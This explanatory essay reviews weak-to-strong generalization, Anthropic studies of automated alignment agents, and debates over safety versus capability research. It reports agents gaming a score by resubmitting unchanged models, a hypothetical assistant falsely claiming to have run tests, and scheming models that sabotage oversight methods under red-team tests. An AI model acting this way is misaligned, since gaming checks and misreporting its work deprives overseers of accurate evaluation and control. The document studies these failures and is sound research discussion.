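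They suspect that their question failed to elicit everything the base model could do. Letting the model reason before answering might help, but they did not test this. The earlier work on unsupervised elicitation gives their view some support, because a different consistency method elicited useful preference labels from a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. But even if they are right, the result shows how easily the method can fail when a developer changes the model and the data. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with, and recommends giving the agents several datasets during the search.

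### Training models to behave better

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used several benchmarks at once, this time to measure misbehaviour. They had AI agents reduce ten kinds of it in other models: deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Wen and Kirchner also worked on the April experiment, so this is not an independent check of it.

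Scoring agents on such failures was not new. A few months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had presented an agent that lowers a model's rate of sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks.

In the main August experiments, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They trained small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. For each benchmark, the score was:

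gap closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

This metric measures how far training moved the model from its original behaviour toward a perfect score. It resembles performance gap recovered (PGR), but PGR's scale runs from the weak supervisor's performance to that of a model trained on correct labels.

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall. This discourages methods that fix only one version of a problem. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimize a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalize.

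They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions. They counted damage as clear if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test lay entirely below the original model's. A method could still pass if it caused a small loss or any gain in these abilities. For example, it might reduce hallucination by making the model better at reading its sources. The check therefore rules out safety gains that clearly reduce these capabilities, but it does not completely separate safety gains from capability gains.

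The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on an unseen benchmark. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers tested the selected methods with Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations. The trained models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. The Petri results are the strongest evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour, because neither the agents nor the researchers used Petri to choose a method in these experiments.

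For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, but could not test and revise them. The agents' best methods outperformed the researchers' methods on all seven failures for which researchers had submitted ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the figure for people is the average of six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The agents' top score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it somewhat overstates how well the method works.

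A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from the cheating attempts, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might be more difficult to catch.

### What each score rewards

In April, an agent raised its score by making a student model better at predicting which response people prefer. Nobody used the student models to train an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how an assistant would behave. A better preference predictor could make an assistant more harmless, more helpful or simply more pleasing, depending on the preferences. The production test used preferences about helpfulness, which any developer would want to predict even if it wasn't working on safety.

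In August, an agent raised its score by changing what a model did. Deception most clearly shows the difference between what a model knows and what it does, because the study defines deception as stating something the model privately knows to be false, so a model could have all the relevant knowledge and still fail.

But the August study is not a weak-to-strong experiment. The agents were much more capable than the small models they trained, and no weak supervisor provided labels. The rules, however, forbade training on text from the agents or from any model larger than the target, and 74% of the methods instead used the target model's own outputs. On sycophancy, nearly all of them trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had produced itself. This is a form of elicitation, since the model could already give such answers and training made them more common.

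Another test came closer to having a weak model supervise a strong one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, a dataset of only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

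The two models were nearly equal, however, with scores of 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many benchmarks. The early Opus model had already trained on some data relevant to alignment. This time Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer a held-out test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now a large part of training a capable model.

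Both studies depended on people to choose a suitable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where success is easy to verify, from fuzzy ones, where even experts may disagree. They place the April experiment at an early stage of automation, where agents optimize a measure of alignment and people judge what the results mean. At a later stage, they suggest, agents might do work like inventing weak-to-strong generalization and PGR in the first place. They expect mistakes in such work to be hard to find, because training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

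Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate fuzzy work, such as planning a research project. Bowkis and colleagues argue that under plans of this kind, developers would have to predict how the training generalizes, because they could not measure performance on the fuzzy task directly. The April experiment illustrates the difficulty, since researchers needed correct labels to discover that the second-best method failed on code.

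## Arguments over whether this is safety or capability research

The agents in Anthropic's April experiment raised their score, but researchers disagree about whether such a gain would be progress in safety or in capability. Some consider weak-to-strong training one of the two main approaches to supervising superhuman AI. Others doubt that it is an alignment method at all, or worry that such research mostly speeds up the arrival of powerful systems.

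### Two answers to weak supervision

Soon after the 2023 paper appeared, Ansh Radhakrishnan, with help from three colleagues, compared its approach with scalable oversight. Both approaches start from the problem that supervised learning relies on labellers who are better at the task than the model. Scalable oversight tries to restore that condition by strengthening the supervisor, for example by having two copies of a model argue against each other. Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor weak and tries to make the model learn the right thing from flawed labels.

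Radhakrishnan thinks researchers should treat scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as one field, combine them freely and test each against the other. In one of his examples, a person asks a model to criticize two responses, then chooses the better one and records their confidence in the choice. Developers then train a reward model either on the confident choices only or on all of them with an added loss that encourages confident predictions. The critiques reduce the number of wrong labels, and the training method reduces the effect of those that remain.

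Leike takes a similar view in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He writes that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expects developers to use both. Weak-to-strong training could cover tasks where scalable oversight helps little, such as those where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Developers could also use it as a test, by training their best model with scalable oversight and then scoring its behaviour with a reward model trained on human labels with weak-to-strong methods.

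Leike's target for these methods is a model up to four orders of magnitude beyond human level, measured in effective pretraining compute. If naive weak-to-strong training covers one order of magnitude, and people's ability to judge work they could not do themselves covers another one or two, scalable oversight has to cover only the last one or two. Some evidence about judging comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Leike's team saw a gap of about two to three orders of magnitude between how well its human workers could write responses and how well they could evaluate them. But he calls the target of four an educated guess, and his calculation adds the methods' contributions together, though they would cover less in total if the methods failed on the same questions.

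Weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight were hard to study together in 2023. Radhakrishnan points out that a supervisor must be able to follow basic instructions before scalable oversight can help it, and the GPT-2-level supervisor in OpenAI's experiments was far below that level. Even small chat models can now follow instructions, so this is less of an obstacle.

### The leap of faith

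The two approaches differ most when nobody can check the result. In that case, weak-to-strong training requires what Leike calls a "leap of faith". A developer may know how the method performed elsewhere and may be able to verify a few answers at great expense, but has to trust the rest.

Radhakrishnan handles this problem by testing methods under two assumptions. One is that the model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Researchers can then choose a subject with known answers, hide the answers and see which method performs best without them. This test, called sandwiching, works for both approaches.

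The second assumption is that the model is scheming in whatever way would do the most damage. To test a method under this assumption, a red team trains copies of the model to sabotage the method, and the blue team that designed it has to show that it still works on those copies. Radhakrishnan thinks this test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods. Some of them read a model's internal activations, so the red team has to be free to reshape those activations, and a real schemer is likely to have less control over them. He still does not see how developers could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on a scheming model, though he does not consider this fatal.

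A commenter on his post is more pessimistic, and expects that no weak-to-strong method could pass the red-team test, while some forms of scalable oversight could. There is good reason to expect this difference, because people still judge the answer in scalable oversight, although they need help. In weak-to-strong training, the model's own tendencies determine what it does beyond the labels, and developers cannot trust those tendencies if the model is scheming. But scalable oversight has a similar problem, since the help often comes from the model being supervised.

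Radhakrishnan also suggests replacing the leap with one he considers easier, in which the model has to generalize to a new subject but not to a higher level of difficulty. Designing secure cryptographic protocols, for example, may be as hard as AI safety research, but people have worked on cryptography for much longer and can check the results. Developers could supervise a model well on such subjects and hope that its good performance carries over to safety research. A scheming model could still tell the subjects apart and behave well only in the one that people can check.

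Leike would rather back up generalization with consistency checks. A model's claims should agree with its answers to the same question in different words, with what researchers find in its internals, and with the claims of a copy trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods. Each check makes it harder to lie consistently, and Leike hopes that lying consistently across enough of them would take more ability than the best models have. Weak-to-strong training would then have to accomplish much less than if it were the only way to steer a superhuman model. However, the checks are not independent, because the copy comes from the same pretrained model as the original and may share its false beliefs or its reasons for lying.

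Some answers may be impossible to check, even with great effort. A commenter on *OpenAI Superalignment weak to strong generalization* argues that a superhuman alignment researcher would probably have to solve hard philosophical problems, and doubts that anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Another commenter replies that this may not matter if people use the model only for uncontroversial purposes, such as extending life. Restricting the model in this way would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out the alignment research that OpenAI wanted from such a model.

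### Whether it is a technique at all

In a 2025 discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant asked whether weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique at all. Scalable oversight is often defined broadly, as roughly the reliable supervision of models that may be more capable than people. Under that definition, the 2023 experiment is a small-scale version of the problem on which researchers can test methods, rather than a method itself, like debate or AI-written critiques. Anthropic also uses the broad definition and treats weak-to-strong supervision as a version of the problem that scalable oversight has to solve.

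The one answer in the discussion largely agrees. It uses the term for a phenomenon, and for the research area that studies how a stronger student learns what a weaker teacher is trying to show it. That is too general to be a technique. A procedure that specified how people give demonstrations and how the model learns from them could be a technique, and could use the phenomenon. This distinction divides the existing work sensibly, since the confidence loss and bootstrapping are techniques, while the performance gap recovered (PGR) by naive finetuning is a measurement.

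The same participant also asked why anyone would use a weak model's labels if the strong model is not deceptive, which OpenAI's plan assumes. In that case, a developer could simply ask the strong model for the labels. The question got only an indirect answer, which was that people should be the weak teachers in the end, though a weaker AI that developers trust might supply some extra training data.

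In Wen and colleagues' experiments with unsupervised elicitation, the strong model's own labels often worked well but failed when it could not infer what people wanted. A weak supervisor is therefore useful mainly for showing the model what people want, and an honest model may not need one if a short description is enough.

The 2025 essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* argues that the subject is relevant to alignment, but that solving it would not necessarily solve alignment. The exception is a solution so strong that models always generalized correctly in practice, which the essay says would both solve alignment and produce superintelligence.

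The essay's author doubts that current methods lead there. If they work by bringing out good behaviour that the model saw in pretraining, their ceiling should be roughly the best behaviour in that data, which in many fields is that of top human experts. This would limit their value for both safety and capability. The author also contacted one of the researchers behind the 2023 paper, who had stopped working on the method because it sometimes fails.

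### Safe methods have to compete

Another argument is that weak-to-strong methods do improve capability, and that a useful safety method has to. If a developer keeps its model safe by allowing only work that people can check, a competitor without this rule can sell a more capable product, and the careful developer will lose customers or drop the rule. Developers will therefore keep using a safety method only if it reduces performance very little. Weak-to-strong training is designed to meet this condition. On this view, a high PGR is good for safety because it means that a developer gives up little performance by relying on weak supervision.

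Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes how this pressure grows. As AI systems improve, developers who refuse to let them make decisions fall further behind those who do, until AI does nearly all the work of building and aligning new systems. The post suggests measuring the effort required to do this safely by comparing the research needed to keep AI systems trustworthy at a given level of capability with the research needed to reach that level. The safety effort could be negligible, or it could be ten times the capability effort, which few developers would take on voluntarily.

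The competitiveness argument gives a reason to want safety methods that preserve performance, but it does not make every method that improves performance a safety method. The argument is also weaker where rules bind all competitors, because a developer then loses less by being careful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a safety method that also made products better. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He saw RLHF as a basic solution that researchers had to build before they could study its failures and move on to methods such as debate. He expects safety research to account for only a small part of capability progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed that progress up. He also thinks it would be risky to hold back techniques that make AI more useful, because people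 would underestimate what AI can do and progress would be more abrupt once they found out. He compares holding them back to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

A commenter on the post replies that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. The commenter attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimates that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answers that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was a conversational assistant that many people could easily use, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

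The two came closer once they compared figures, and by the end they were arguing about the size of the acceleration rather than whether it had happened. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size. He guessed that it might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, by one or two weeks, and by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The commenter thought this money would speed up AGI perhaps three to five times as much as other AI investment. All of these numbers are informed guesses at best.

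Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and he accepts that this reasoning applies to the harms of his work as well as its benefits. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* sets a stricter standard, rejecting the arguments that others would soon do the same work and that holding back leads to sudden progress later. It accepts that speeding up AGI might sometimes be necessary, but requires much stronger evidence than people usually offer.

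Weak-to-strong methods have probably accelerated AI progress much less than RLHF did. RLHF helped turn base models into products, whereas the one method from Anthropic's April experiment that researchers tried on a production model made no clear difference. This is only partly reassuring, because the methods do not yet work reliably, which has limited their safety benefits as well as their commercial effect. If they become reliable, both could increase at the same time.

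### Speeding up only the abilities that safety needs

A more selective strategy is to advance the particular abilities that safety research requires. Redwood Research argues that to take over this work, AI systems would need not only ordinary research skill but also skill at messy conceptual questions and at decisions whose results are slow to appear or hard to judge. Because more capable systems are more likely to scheme, Redwood recommends handing the work to systems only slightly above the minimum level required. It would therefore help if the necessary abilities arrived before more dangerous ones.

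Companies may underinvest in these abilities because customers can't easily tell good conceptual work from bad. A commenter on *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* praises the post for asking which capabilities are "differentially useful and unsatisfied by the market". Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies a related idea to proposed joint projects between countries. Better weak-to-strong methods would fit the strategy well because they are meant for tasks without reliable labels.

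A LessWrong post argues against all such proposals, mainly because the same weaknesses hold back safety research and AI research in general. A model that reasons better without ground truth will be better at both. Its example is the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers but helped lead to today's reasoning models. Faster progress would also leave less time for slower plans, such as negotiating a pause in AI development or building technology to verify one.

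The post also argues that conceptual ability may not be what is missing. Current models flatter their users and are sometimes dishonest, so developers could not trust their safety research even if it looked excellent. Work on making models trustworthy would help the same plan with less risk of advancing other capabilities. The post also points out a tension between two claims made in defense of these projects: that progress on conceptual reasoning is within reach but neglected by companies, and that outsiders are unlikely to advance capabilities because companies have already made all the easy gains. The author admits being uncertain, and would reconsider if someone showed that a method could improve one narrow ability without improving others.

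Whether lost time matters depends on how much of the work researchers can do in parallel. *A note about differential technological development* gives an example in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years no matter how many people work on them. A project that speeds up the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer would do more harm than good if those four problems were already short of time. But Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems close to being dangerous. If he is right, the years before such systems exist are worth less than the example implies.

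Supporters can also reply that the right comparison is between models with equal conceptual ability. If a new method lets a smaller model reach the level that safety research needs, the developer can use that model instead of a larger one that would be better at deceiving people. But this works only if the developer stops at the smaller model. A developer who applies the method to the largest model available gets a system that is better at both safety research and scheming.

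The objection about shared weaknesses is the most serious one for weak-to-strong training, because the mathematics is the same for any task and related methods have already improved models' mathematical reasoning. The objection about trust is less serious here, because a weak-to-strong method that made a model honest would directly help with trust.

### Four ways to classify the work

People in these disputes often use different tests for whether research counts as safety research. Four common tests are the authors' intent, the subject of the task, whether someone else would pay for the work, and whether it changes how a model behaves. The table applies them to the confidence loss on science questions and to a judgement about honesty that developers might elicit from a superhuman model.

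| Test | Confidence loss on science questions | Elicited honesty judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' intent | Safety | Safety |
| Subject of the task | General knowledge | Safety, if people cannot check the statements themselves |
| Who would pay anyway | Anyone with cheap, unreliable labels | Developers who want fewer false answers, at least where customers would notice |
| Change in conduct | More correct answers | None until developers use it to train or monitor a model |

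Intent does not distinguish the two cases, because Burns and colleagues hoped that both would help align superhuman models. Intent is also a poor guide to what a method does. Burns and colleagues note that the confidence loss is closely related to conditional entropy minimization, which Grandvalet and Bengio published in 2004 for training models with few labels. Researchers can also easily misjudge their own intent. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warns that most of the ways research could help alignment have not happened yet, so researchers can argue for almost any conclusion and will be inclined to favour their own work.

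However, researchers' intent influences what they check. Burns and colleagues spent much of their paper on imitation of the supervisor and on pretraining leakage, which a team interested only in higher accuracy could have ignored. They would take it as a bad sign if their findings never became useful with current models. But they warn that alignment researchers often prioritize present usefulness over methods that would still work on superhuman models.

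Science questions and honesty judgements take the same form. In these experiments, a model answers a science question by deciding whether a proposed answer is correct, and a model that judges honesty similarly decides whether a statement is true. The statements differ in how easily people can check them. Anyone can look up a fact about photosynthesis, but people may be unable to verify an AI system's claim that its code contains no back door. A method that works on the first kind of statement is a safety result only if it also works on the second, and a test on science questions cannot establish that.

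Funders can decide where to spend money partly by asking who else would pay for the work. Companies have an obvious reason to fund anything that gets better performance from cheap labels, so the confidence loss needs little support from people who care mainly about safety. Companies also want their models to make fewer false statements, but customers can reward them only for improvements they notice. The case for outside funding is therefore strongest for work on reducing false statements that customers cannot check. Few people seem to work on this problem. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization, though this would miss people who study similar methods under other names. Still, commercial interest does not disqualify a safety method, and the competitiveness argument treats it as an advantage.

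A change in behavior is the most direct evidence that a method makes a model safer. Experiments with the confidence loss have shown only that a student gives more correct answers and copies fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. Eliciting a model's judgement of honesty does not necessarily change its behavior either, because a model can recognize a false statement and still make it. Suppose an assistant often claims to have run tests on its code when it has not. A developer could use the elicited judgement to penalize such claims during training. The assistant might then stop making them, or it might learn to make false claims that escape the penalty. To find out which, the developer would have to compare the trained assistant's claims with a record of the tests it ran.
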